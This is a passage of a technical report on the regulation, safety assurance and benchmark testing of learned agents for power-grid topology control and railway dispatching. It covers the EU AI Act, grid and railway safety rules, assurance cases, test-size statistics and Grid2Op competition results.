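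For high-risk railway products, the new article lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and require a test plan agreed with the competent railway authority. It must also make sure that the bodies in charge of the tracks remove practical obstacles to access. This helps a manufacturer that wants to test an AI-based train protection function more than a railway that wants to test a dispatching agent, which may not be high-risk.

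### Grid operation rules

Regulation 2017/1485, the European rulebook for transmission operation, sets duties for the transmission system operator but contains no procedure for approving control-room software. The duties are the same whether a person or software chooses the switching action. The operator must define security limits for every element of its grid, covering voltage, short-circuit current and thermal rating, including any temporary overload it allows. It must also prepare remedial actions when its contingency analysis finds a problem.

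The permitted remedial actions include nearly everything a learned agent might do: changing the topology, moving transformer taps, switching capacitors and reactors, and redispatch. The operator must choose the most effective and economically efficient actions and activate them as close to real time as the situation allows. If an action affects other operators, it must assess the impact with them. These duties define much of the operating envelope. If an agent chose a cheap topology action without regard to a neighbour's grid, its operator would be in breach even if the action worked.

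The regulation is also written for control rooms run by people. Staff in charge of real-time operation must complete a training programme and be certified by their company before they may work there unsupervised. There is no equivalent requirement for software. The closest rules cover special protection schemes, which respond automatically to a disturbance, for example by disconnecting a power station when a certain line trips. An operator that uses one must evaluate what happens if it functions incorrectly, coordinate its settings with neighbouring operators and verify that it is comparably reliable to the grid's primary protection. It is debatable whether a closed-loop congestion agent would count as such a scheme. If it did, the operator would find it very hard to show that a trained policy is comparably reliable, because primary protection uses relays with fixed settings that engineers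 can test one by one.

North America has a similar gap. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its TOP-001 standard requires a transmission operator to maintain reliability by its own actions or by issuing operating instructions, which NERC defines as commands by operating personnel. PER-003 requires the operator to staff its real-time positions with NERC-certified people. An advisory tool doesn't change this arrangement, because a certified person still makes the decision. Under closed-loop control, the standards do not make clear who is performing the certified task when the agent switches a line. NERC staff have begun to discuss AI in a white paper.

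The existing category closest to a learned agent is the remedial action scheme, which detects predetermined conditions and automatically takes corrective action, including reconfiguring the grid. Before such a scheme goes into service, the reliability coordinator, which oversees several operators' grids, must review it, including what would happen if it operated when it should not. NERC excludes automatic sequences that a system operator starts manually, so an agent whose every action needs approval would probably stay outside the category. A closed-loop agent might fall inside it, but it responds to patterns learned in training, which are hard to describe as predetermined conditions. An operator would do well to request the review anyway, because it is the only established procedure that nearly fits.

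### The Common Safety Method on railways

Railways have a procedure that can accommodate a learned agent, the Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment, which is set out in Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013. It covers technical, operational and organisational changes, so it applies both to new dispatching software and to a new division of work between software and staff.

The organisation making the change, called the proposer, first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, and national rules do not already define what is significant, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. The proposer considers six criteria: the worst credible outcome of a failure, novelty, complexity, how well staff can monitor the change, whether they can reverse it, and its combined effect with recent changes that the proposer judged insignificant.

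A closed-loop dispatching agent does fairly well on the first criterion, because the proposer may take into account safety barriers outside the system, such as the interlocking. It does badly on novelty and complexity. Staff can monitor it and return to manual dispatching, at least while they stay in practice. Under the last criterion, a railway cannot avoid a full assessment by introducing the agent in small steps and calling each one minor. Taking the criteria together, an infrastructure manager should treat closed-loop dispatching as a significant change. An advisory version probably is not significant, but the manager still has to document why.

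For a significant change, the proposer defines the system, identifies its hazards and shows in one of three ways that each risk is acceptable.

The easiest way to show that a hazard is acceptably controlled is to follow a recognised code of practice, but none exists for learned dispatching agents. Another way is to compare the system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use. The existing arrangement can serve as the reference for conflicting routes, because the agent's decisions would reach the tracks through the interlocking, as a human dispatcher's already do. This comparison does not cover hazards that depend on how the agent behaves, such as trains blocking each other in a pattern no dispatcher would create.

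For those hazards, the proposer has to estimate the risk explicitly, for example how often the agent would leave trains stranded, for how long, and how often passengers would then climb down onto the track. An independent assessment body examines the process and its results and writes a safety assessment report. The proposer then signs a declaration that it has identified the hazards and controls them to an acceptable level.

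A 2015 amendment added numerical design targets for technical systems. If the failure of a function could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the figure is 10⁻⁷.

The 10⁻⁹ target covers failures that lead "directly" to an accident, so it applies to the interlocking rather than to a dispatching agent. If the agent requests a conflicting route, a collision can follow only if the interlocking also fails. Without the interlocking, the railway would have to demonstrate the target for a trained policy, which would take far more operating hours than any trial could supply.

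### Safety integrity levels and the engineering standards

The European railway standards translate such targets into safety integrity levels. Each level corresponds to a range of tolerable dangerous failures per hour for one function, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues explain. The third column gives those ranges in years of continuous operation.

| Level | Tolerable failures per hour | Average time between failures | Railway example |
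|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | Interlocking of the Copenhagen metro |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | Door control of the Copenhagen metro |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | Server that sent speed restrictions to the Cambrian line |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | |

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast these figures with the accuracy of AI models, typically between 80% and 99%. The two measure different things, because many wrong answers are harmless, but the gap is still enormous. An agent that makes 100 decisions an hour and gets 99% of them right makes one mistake every hour. If each mistake were dangerous, the agent's failure rate would be at least 100,000 times the limit for even the lowest level.

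Three standards describe how to reach a safety integrity level. EN 50126 divides the life of a railway system into phases, from concept to decommissioning, and specifies the safety work for each. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and requires a safety case, a structured file of evidence on quality management, safety management and technical safety. EN 50716, published in 2023, replaced separate software standards for signalling and for trains. It prescribes development and testing techniques according to the integrity level.

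EN 50716 suits software that engineers write from requirements, where they can trace each requirement to a piece of code and each piece of code to a test. A trained policy also has requirements and tests, but between them are thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing earlier work by Peleska and colleagues, that current European railway standards give no concrete pathway for machine learning in autonomous train control. EN 50128, the signalling standard that EN 50716 replaced, mentioned AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advised against it at all four integrity levels.

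ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, partly fills the gap. It builds on IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and explains which of that standard's methods fail for AI. Code coverage, for instance, measures how much of a program the tests have run, but a test can run every line of a neural network's code and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs. The report instead recommends protective system architectures, robust training and monitoring during operation. It also grades uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function. The lowest grades cover AI that is outside the safety function and either affects it indirectly or is separated well enough not to affect it.

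That grading suits a dispatching agent, which is outside the interlocking but can still affect it, for example by sending it many more conflicting requests than a person would. But a technical report only offers guidance, so a product cannot be certified against it. Its intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in 2026, so an operator cannot yet base a contract on it.

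### Two agents side by side

The table shows how the rules apply to two agents in the EU: an advisory topology tool that a transmission system operator trained in-house, and a closed-loop agent that reorders trains above the interlocking.

| | Advisory topology tool | Closed-loop dispatching agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Annex III if it is a safety component, which is arguable | Probably not high-risk. Section B removes most duties if it is |
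| Main sector rule | Regulation 2017/1485 | Regulation 402/2013 |
| Outside check before use | None required by either rule | Independent assessment body, if the change is significant |
| Documents in any case | Reasons for the AI Act classification, failure analysis, security limits, contingency list, agreements with neighbours on shared remedial actions, updated staff training programme | Reasons for the AI Act classification, reasons for the decision on significance |
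| Further documents | If high-risk: risk management file, data records, technical documentation, instructions, test results, quality management system, declaration of conformity, registration, monitoring plan | If significant: system definition, hazard record, risk assessment, safety assessment report, proposer's declaration |
| Engineering standards | No dedicated standard for learned agents | EN 50126 for the life cycle, EN 50716 at its lowest level ("basic integrity") if the agent carries no safety function, the interlocking's existing safety case under EN 50129 |

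The AI Act may require less of the railway than of the grid operator, even though the railway's dispatching agent has much more authority than the grid operator's topology tool, which only gives advice. However, the railway must also satisfy an independent assessor under railway rules. If the topology tool is not high-risk, the grid operator can put it into service without any outside review. It should still commission an independent review, and could use the hazard record from the Common Safety Method as a template.

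Both operators should also draw up written agreements with suppliers. If the topology tool is high-risk, the AI Act requires its provider to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it, except for certain free and open-source components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Cybersecurity law adds duties for both operators.

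### Does rail lack a certification route?

Some researchers think that missing standards keep AI out of safety-critical railway work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that the industry currently confines AI to applications that are not safety-critical, and that laws and standards still give no clear guidelines for the rest. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, find a more basic obstacle in how rail workers judge safety. They interviewed eight current and former rail workers, recruited with the help of the British drivers' union ASLEF. Drivers and people who had designed routes tended to judge safety by the past record. When asked how they assured a new line, the designers said in effect that they followed guidelines written for earlier routes and updated after incidents. Eight people are a small sample, but codes of practice and reference systems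 also depend on past experience, and a learned agent has no such record.

One argument is that the agent does not need certification as a safety system if something outside it keeps the railway safe. Engineers have long relied on this kind of separation. In the Austrian Elektra interlocking, which dates from the 1980s, one program works out the commands and a second, built from explicit safety rules, checks them. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite Elektra's rule-based expert system as an example of a model whose decisions auditors can fully understand.

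Existing standards are largely sufficient for dispatching agents. The complaint about missing standards comes mainly from research on driverless trains, where the AI itself performs a safety function, such as recognising a signal or a person on the track, and there may be no independent system to catch its mistakes. A dispatching agent only requests routes, and the interlocking already has a safety case that covers refusing dangerous ones. An infrastructure manager can therefore seek acceptance for such an agent now, under the Common Safety Method, without waiting for TS 22440.

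However, the safety claim covers only what the outside system checks. The interlocking's safety case does not cover stranded passengers, missing speed restrictions or movements that staff authorise by voice, so the infrastructure manager has to control those hazards separately. The manager also has to confirm that the safety case still holds if the agent requests routes far more often than people did.

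A grid operator has no certified barrier of this kind. The nearest substitute is the separate N-1 check on each proposed action. Engineers can develop and test the software for that check by established methods, which they cannot do for the trained policy. But neither the European nor the North American grid rules set a safety integrity level or reliability target for such a check, so the operator would have to set the target itself and justify it to its regulator.

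## Turning the requirements into claims that can be tested

A grid operator that sets its own reliability target has to show that it has met the target, and a railway that estimates a risk explicitly has to back up the estimate. Both can use an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. It starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a test, a calculation or a record can settle each of them. For example, the claim that an agent "is safe" is too broad to test, but an engineer can run the contingency analysis on each of the agent's proposals from last winter and count how many would have left a line over its limit after a loss on the contingency list.

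### How AMLAS-RL builds the argument

AMLAS is a method for building an assurance case while developing a machine-learning component trained on labelled examples, such as an object detector. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

The work has six stages. The team first decides what the component will do, where it will operate and which of the system's safety requirements depend on it. It then rewrites those requirements so that engineers can train and test the component against them. For an object detector, a requirement might limit how often it misses a pedestrian. A single action by an agent is seldom safe or unsafe by itself, so the agent's requirements have to cover sequences of actions.

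In the third stage of AMLAS, the team assembles datasets. A reinforcement learning agent usually gets its data from a simulator, so AMLAS-RL replaces this step with a training plan, a plan for the developers' own tests and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so they cannot tune the agent to the tests. The simulator must meet the AMLAS standards for data. For a voltage agent, it would have to calculate reactive power correctly, cover winter peaks and maintenance outages, and supply the same measurements the control room receives.

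The developers then train and compare candidate agents, and the verification team tests the best one. In the last stage, the team tests the agent inside the complete system and logs the sequence of states that led to each error. If the agent fails a requirement, the team may have to go back to an earlier stage.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its destination before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 random missions, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle 7.6% of the time. The verification team's 500 random missions gave similar results. But when the team ran 250 missions that started close to the obstacle, the success rate dropped to 57.6%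 and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. The random missions had not revealed this weakness because few of them started so close to the obstacle.

Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. The requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the tests report an average of 15.9, so many missions could have exceeded the limit. With 1,000 missions, chance can also shift the measured success rate by about three percentage points either way, so 60.2% does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. An operator should state both the limit for each episode and the required confidence in the claim. The operator would also be adapting a new method, which has been applied only to the vehicle so far, with a physical robot next.

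### A short case for a topology agent

The operator of the congestion agent described earlier might claim that, with staff approving each action, the agent relieves overloads at least as well as current practice and leads to a breach of security limits less than once in ten years. The table breaks this claim into parts.

| Claim | Evidence | Sign of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can operate only the listed breakers | Attempts to send other commands from its account | Any other breaker responds |
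| No proposal that reaches staff would leave the grid outside its limits, now or after a listed loss | Separate AC contingency analysis of every proposal, tested with deliberately bad ones | The analysis passes a bad proposal |
| The simulator predicts what switching does to the real grid | Measurements from before and after past switching actions | Errors exceed the safety margin on line limits |
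| The agent relieves overloads at least as well as staff do | Replays of past days alongside the staff's recorded plans | It beats only a grid on which nobody acts |
| The agent hands over while redispatch can still help | Timed tests in which no listed action works | Staff have less time left than they need |
| Staff reject bad proposals | Trials with planted errors | Staff approve most of them |

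The operator should test the simulator first, because replays on an inaccurate simulator would prove nothing about the agent. For a railway dispatching agent, the interlocking's safety case already covers conflicting routes, so the main new claim would be that the agent does not leave trains blocking each other. The operator would test this claim by simulating disruptions.

### Choosing what the agent has to beat

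In the junction example, if the fast train is ten minutes late, an agent that lets the regional train go first reduces total delay by 30% compared with keeping the timetable order. If the dispatcher would also have let the regional train go first, the agent has not reduced delay compared with the dispatcher.

Control rooms already switch lines to relieve congestion. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, says it regularly configures its network efficiently to limit costs. Grid researchers, however, often compare their agents with doing nothing, as Zetto and colleagues did.

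Scoring a learned agent against a passive baseline overstates its benefit over what human planners already achieve. Preuschoff, Fester and colleagues (2024) found such a difference with a conventional optimiser in *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid*. They applied the optimiser, which chooses topology and redispatch together, to real planning data. In their example results, it reduced the quantity it was minimising by 50.7%, but the topology measures that German planners had scheduled a day ahead already achieved about 70% of that reduction and took much less effort to carry out. If the quantity is 100 without topology measures, the planners bring it down to about 65 and the optimiser to about 49, which is about 24% lower than the planners' result. When each topology had to stay in place for a minimum time, the optimiser's proposals became more practicable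 but no longer matched the planners' results.

The agent also has to beat conventional software, since the operator could install that instead. One program to compare it with is ToOp, an open-source optimiser that LF Energy (2026), a foundation for open-source energy software, credits to the German operator 50Hertz. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026), ToOp makes random changes to the topology, calculates the flows after each listed loss and keeps the best result for every combination of lines disconnected, substations split and connections moved. Staff can therefore choose between cautious and drastic plans. On one grid, ToOp tried 768,064 topologies in three minutes using the DC approximation, then ran AC contingency analyses on the most promising ones.

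Westerbeck and colleagues measured overload by adding up the amounts by which the worst listed loss would push each line over its limit. ToOp reduced the total from 1,269 MW to 160 MW on one operator's grid and from 2,637 MW to 905 MW on another's. Each result covers a single time step on one historical day, and the researchers warn that other time steps give very different results. In the second case, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the AC stage. About a quarter failed because they made the overloads worse in the AC calculation, although the DC calculation had shown an improvement. If an agent's developers report only DC results, the operator should rerun the proposals in AC before comparing them with ToOp's.

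Planners are evaluating ToOp at two transmission system operators that currently choose topologies by hand. The software takes just under 15 minutes, which leaves German planners about half an hour of their usual 45 minutes to review its proposals, so a learned agent would gain little by answering faster in day-ahead planning. Speed could matter more close to real time, but ToOp spends seven of those minutes importing the grid model, and the separate check on an agent's proposals would also need that import. LF Energy reports that developers have now coupled ToOp with software that plans redispatch, which makes it a stronger competitor to learned agents.

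TenneT formally required that its GridOptions tool be compared with the operators' own strategies. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) reports that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20% compared with no switching. It also reports a significant improvement on the strategies that operators often consider, but gives no figure. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* (Holzhüter, Lytaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to compare learned power-flow calculations with conventional solvers before testing agents on real grids. That comparison will show how well the learned calculations perform, but operators also need to know whether the resulting decisions are better.

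For a fair comparison, the operator should replay the same days for the agent, the optimiser and the recorded staff plans. All three should rely on the forecast available at the time, use the same permitted actions and go through the same AC check. If the agent is given the measured wind output while the planners had only a forecast, it could score better for that reason alone.

### What operators measure besides the reward

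An agent rewarded only for keeping the grid running gets the same score whether it switches once a day or every five minutes, but the difference would matter a great deal to staff. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes four objectives that TenneT uses to judge a plan that assigns one topology to each hour of the next day. Lower values are better for every objective. The reference topology is the layout with all couplers between busbars closed.

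| Objective | How to calculate it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Worst N-1 loading | Highest loading of any line in any hour after any single listed loss, as a percentage of its limit | Anything above 100% is an overload |
| Topological depth | Largest number of extra busbars created by open couplers in any hour | Splitting substations makes the grid more complex |
| Number of switches | How often the topology changes from one hour to the next | Switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of failure or error |
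| Time outside the reference topology | Number of hours spent in any other layout | Operators often prefer to use the reference layout |

Groeneveld and colleagues kept the four objectives separate and looked for plans that could not be improved on one without getting worse on another. They studied a very congested day on part of the Dutch grid, when N-1 loading in the reference topology reached 144%. Within set limits on depth and switching, an exact method found 83 different optimal trade-offs. Avoiding overloads meant staying out of the reference topology all day, though a single switch could be enough. The best version of an evolutionary search, given 30 minutes of computing time, found nine of the 83 trade-offs and no plan without overloads.

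The complete set could be used to check a learned agent's plans. A plan with a worst loading of 103% might look respectable if the operator doesn't know that a plan without overloads existed. However, the set relies on DC calculations, assumes that forecasts are correct and covers only one day. The exact method also cannot yet limit the number of busbar operations needed to move from one topology to the next, which TenneT wants.

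German operators have many more requirements. In the InnOpTEM project, researchers held workshops with planners and control-room staff from all four German transmission system operators and translated their requirements into a mathematical problem. *InnOpTEM* (Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team could not include every requirement because the problem became too complex and some data were missing. The team developed four methods, one based on reinforcement learning, and found potential to reduce redispatch. But staff would still have to check the methods' proposals extensively, especially for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power shifted into lower-voltage grids.

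*Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on topology actions. A conventional optimiser can include only four of them directly: current and voltage limits in the operator's own grid, the same limits in neighbouring and lower-voltage grids, keeping the grid connected, and planned outages. The other ten include short-circuit currents, the order of switching, the availability of staff and what is needed to restore the grid after a blackout. In a simulated 12-hour example, an optimiser reduced its objective by 47.3% but needed 76 switching actions, which the researchers did not expect control-room staff to accept. For the last seven hours, it alternated between two topologies. Using one of them throughout made the objective at most 0.5% worse.

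An operator can find out what its staff require by showing them proposals. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed topologies to operators, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" and turned the answers into constraints. If staff keep objecting that an agent switches too much, for example, the operator could add a claim that the agent proposes no more than four actions per shift.

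The EU project AI4REALNET has developed measures for railways and air traffic control as well as grids. CORDIS reports 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, covering technical performance, robustness and the division of work between AI and people, including staff workload and trust. The tests use software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, and measure how well the system recovers. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* provides for two validation campaigns. According to AIODP's *AI4REALNET*, the project ends in March 2027, so an operator deciding in late 2026 may not have the final results.

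To turn an indicator into a claim, the operator has to add a threshold. "Recovery time after losing a measurement" could become "recovers within ten minutes in 95% of trials". Ten minutes might be acceptable on a railway where trains can wait, but too long for a power line that is already overloaded.

### How much testing is enough

Suppose the operator wants harmful decisions to occur less than once in ten years. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so fewer than one in 1,051,200 may be harmful. If decisions are independent and each has probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of *n* harmless decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the agent meets the limit, *n* must be large enough that an agent exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of making *n* harmless decisions in a row. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*,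 which is about 3.15 million decisions, or 30 years of operation.

Even an agent that averages one harmful decision every 100 years would have a 26% chance of failing the test. A test that allowed one harmful decision would have to last about 47 years. Six months of shadow running without a harmful decision would show only that such decisions occur fewer than about six times a year.

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation requires about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 identical agents in parallel would reduce that to 342 years.

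Even these figures hold only if decisions are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. During a three-hour overload, the agent makes 36 decisions about nearly the same state. If it handles the first well, it will probably handle the rest well too, so all 36 provide little more evidence than one. The operator therefore cannot shorten the test by having the agent decide every minute. That would produce 3.15 million decisions in six years, but the test would still cover only six years of weather, faults and outages.

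Dependence can also last for months. If a line is out for maintenance all summer, every hot afternoon may test the same weakness. On a railway, the same trains meet at the same junction every weekday, so a thousand punctual days add little evidence about how an agent handles disruption. Test reports should therefore give the number of distinct situations as well as the number of decisions.

Simulation makes it practical to test this many decisions. If each simulated decision takes two seconds, including AC contingency analysis, 3.15 million decisions take 73 days on one computer or less than a day on 100. But replaying one year of data 30 times does not provide 30 years of evidence, because a frozen policy that always picks its top-ranked action makes the same decisions each time. The operator has to vary weather, demand and outages realistically, and the quality of the results still depends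 on how accurate the simulator is.

Testers can also sample rare situations deliberately. Suppose the agent makes harmful decisions only when two particular lines are out of service together, which is the case for 0.1% of its decisions. To meet the ten-year target, it must then make a harmful decision in fewer than one in 1,051 of those cases. About 3,150 independent tests without a harmful decision would show this, a thousandth of the original number. But if the two lines are actually out together for 1% of decisions, the same tests show only that harmful decisions happen less than once a year. The method also misses dangerous situations that nobody thought to include.

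External barriers make the target more manageable because the operator can test the agent and the barrier separately. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful action less than once in ten days, and a separate check misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these proposals. Harmful actions would then get through less than once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. To support each figure with 95% confidence, the operator would need 30 days of shadow running without a harmful proposal and a test in which the check catches all of 3,000 varied harmful proposals. The 30 days should be spread over the year, since results from a quiet spring month are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in winter.

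This calculation fails if the same fault affects both the agent and the check. Suppose one harmful proposal in 100 results from a wrong thermal limit that the check also uses. The check would miss all of these proposals, and harmful actions could get through about every two and a half years. The 3,000 test proposals would not reveal the problem if they all used correct limits. A check on actions cannot help when the agent fails to act, so the operator still needs evidence that the agent hands over in time.

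A railway dispatching agent needs much less testing, because the strictest target applies to the interlocking. If an infrastructure manager can accept the agent causing trains to block each other once a year, about three years of running without such an event would be enough. Well-chosen simulated disruptions could replace part of that time.

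## Testing grid agents in simulation

Researchers test most topology agents in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission system operator RTE. They usually report how long an agent keeps the simulated grid running. To use that figure in an assurance case, an operator has to know what counts as running, which dangers the simulator includes and how other methods perform on the same grid.

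### How Grid2Op runs an episode

Grid2Op simulates a power grid in five-minute steps. An episode lasts one to four weeks, or roughly 2,000 to 8,000 steps. The usual test grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations, and the largest has 186 lines, 62 generators and 99 loads. Demand and generation follow artificial time series that imitate real ones.

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of events within a step. Random faults come first. In the harder environments, a component called the opponent disconnects a line without warning, as a storm might, and the agent cannot reconnect it for several steps. The agent's action then takes effect, followed by any planned maintenance. Next, the simulator runs an AC power-flow calculation. The episode ends if some demand goes unserved or part of the grid has separated from the rest. Otherwise, the simulator checks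 for overloads and disconnects any line that has been over its limit for more than three steps in a row. The environments in *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) allow only two steps of overload.

The simulator gives the agent 10 to 20 minutes to relieve an overload, regardless of what the line's relay would do in reality. At Landesbergen in 2006, the whole grid split within 17 seconds of the busbar coupling. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, whereas the simulator lets a line stay overloaded until its time runs out.

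In topology tasks, the agent can switch a line on or off or move connections between the two busbars of a substation. If a substation has seven connections and the first stays in place, each of the other six can go on either busbar. That gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, or 63 without the one that puts everything on the same busbar. Each further connection roughly doubles the number, so a substation with 17 connections has 65,535. In other tasks, the agent changes the output of power stations, curtails wind and solar or charges batteries. These actions require only one number per unit, 69 in all on the largest grid.

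The basic score is the survival rate, the share of an episode that passes before the grid collapses. An average of 0.5 over four-week episodes could mean that every episode ends in a blackout after two weeks, or that half the episodes run to the end and the other half fail immediately. So an operator should also ask for the share of episodes completed.

Testing an agent against the opponent does not replace an N-1 check. In the 2022 competition's environment, the opponent could attack only 23 lines, and the agent faces only the attacks that occur during an episode.

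### The competitions of 2019 to 2023

RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to encourage research on such agents. Van der Sar and colleagues trace how the competitions' focus changed. After a small trial round in 2019, the first round of 2020 tested whether the task was feasible, and the second focused on sustainability. The theme in 2021 was trust, and the 2022 and 2023 rounds dealt with carbon-neutral electricity. The 2022 scenarios assumed the generation mix expected in 2050, with only 3% from fossil fuels.

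Most entrants combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules, according to *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024). Others used evolutionary search with planning, or the kind of tree search that chess programs use. Ranking the winners of different years against each other makes little sense. As Marchesini and colleagues note, every round had its own time series, and entrants chose their own inputs and their own ways to shorten the list of possible actions.

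The 2023 round used the 118-substation grid, divided into three zones, and an agent could act in all three at once. Agents could choose from about 75,000 topology actions. Artelys, which also develops decision support for TenneT's control room, won. Its paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes an entry with several parts. A rule prevents any action unless there is congestion or congestion is forecast. A neural network then proposes a topology action. Artelys first trained the network to imitate the best actions from a shortened list, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. If the proposed action does not solve the problem, an optimiser calculates the cheapest redispatch and curtailment, if necessary for several of the proposed topologies. Another rule returns the grid to its original layout when conditions allow. The software simulates each action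 before carrying it out.

| Entrant | Total | Operation | Use of renewables | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The operation score covers the cost of energy losses, redispatch and blackouts. The last column scores the agent's alerts, which it had to raise when it expected to be unable to cope with a line failure in the coming hour. The totals fit weights of 60%, 15% and 25%. On operation and renewables alone, the runner-up would have won by 69.2 to 66.2, so Artelys won because of its alerts. Artelys also claims the top operation score, but the runner-up's is slightly higher in Artelys's own table.

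That result matters to operators because an agent that detects when it can't handle a situation can hand over to staff in time. But learning, optimisation and rules together produced the score. Artelys reports no run without the neural network, so these figures don't show how much the learned part contributed.

A separate track tested agents on a more realistic simulator that they had not seen. Artelys' score fell by 7%, from 66.24 to 61.74. Retraining on a few scenarios raised it to 63.29, recovering about a third of the loss. Artelys regards this performance as robust, and the loss is modest for a change of simulator. But both simulators ran a synthetic grid, and moving from either simulator to a real grid is a bigger change.

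### RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR

The two newer benchmarks, RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR, use fixed tasks, actions and rewards to make results comparable. RTE helped build both. RL2Grid has 39 tasks for a single agent, with episodes of about a month. MARL2Grid-TR divides the grid among several agents, each in charge of a zone.

| Benchmark and task | Best survival of a learned agent | Survival when doing nothing |
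|---|---|---|
| RL2Grid, 14 substations, topology | 0.99 | – |
| RL2Grid, 36 substations, topology, line attacks | 0.29 | – |
| RL2Grid, 118 substations, topology, maintenance only | 0.19 | – |
| RL2Grid, 118 substations, topology, line attacks | 0.28 | – |
| MARL2Grid-TR, 14 substations, topology | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| MARL2Grid-TR, 118 substations, redispatch | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The RL2Grid figures are for the easiest level, at which the agent chooses from only 50 topology actions. RL2Grid selected these by simulating the full set for 72 hours and keeping those after which the grid lasted longest. Even so, the best agent on the 36-substation grid kept it running for only about eight days out of 28. Short training may partly explain this, since each run had to stop after 48 hours. The comparison also lacks a do-nothing agent. The one in MARL2Grid-TR is not a suitable substitute for the large grid,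 because it played shorter episodes with different actions.

Much of the success on the small grid came from a hand-written rule that keeps the agent from acting while every line is below 95% of its limit. The rule raised the score of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, from 0.07 to 0.86, and that of PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps, from 0.74 to 0.99. On the larger grids, a rule that also restores the original layout in calm periods generally worked better, but still not nearly well enough.

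Marchesini and colleagues also tried to teach agents to respect limits. They penalized PPO agents for every violation and kept raising the penalty while violations continued. On the 14-substation grid, the resulting agents performed poorly and still exceeded the permitted number of violations. Their overloads were worse than those of agents trained without the penalty. In MARL2Grid-TR, the best agent of this type survived for 19% of an episode, compared with 18% for doing nothing. For now, an operator cannot rely on training to keep an agent within limits and has to enforce them from outside the agent.

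MARL2Grid-TR tests its agents on two years of data. On the small grid, a group of PPO agents that each controlled a zone reached a survival score of 0.79, compared with 0.38 for a single agent that saw the whole grid. QPLEX, another multi-agent algorithm, scored 0.04, far worse than doing nothing. The do-nothing rule that had helped single agents so much cut the groups' survival to about 0.20. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the rule left the agents too few chances to practise moves that only work in combination.

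On the 118-substation grid, the same method failed at topology control. Marchesini and colleagues give four reasons. One zone alone has more than 65,000 actions, so useful sequences of actions are extremely rare. An action that relieves one zone often overloads a distant line. Agents that see only their own zone cannot easily tell which of their actions caused a later penalty. Early random switching often leaves the grid beyond rescue, so the agents learn little from the rest of the episode.

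Redispatch was easier to learn. A single agent reached a survival rate of 0.67 and a group of agents 0.58, compared with 0.34 for a simple rule that reconnects lines whenever possible. This is a real gain, but operators want learned agents mainly for topology actions, which are cheaper. Even at a survival rate of 0.67, the grid fails on average before the end of the fifth day of the week.

### What the failures look like

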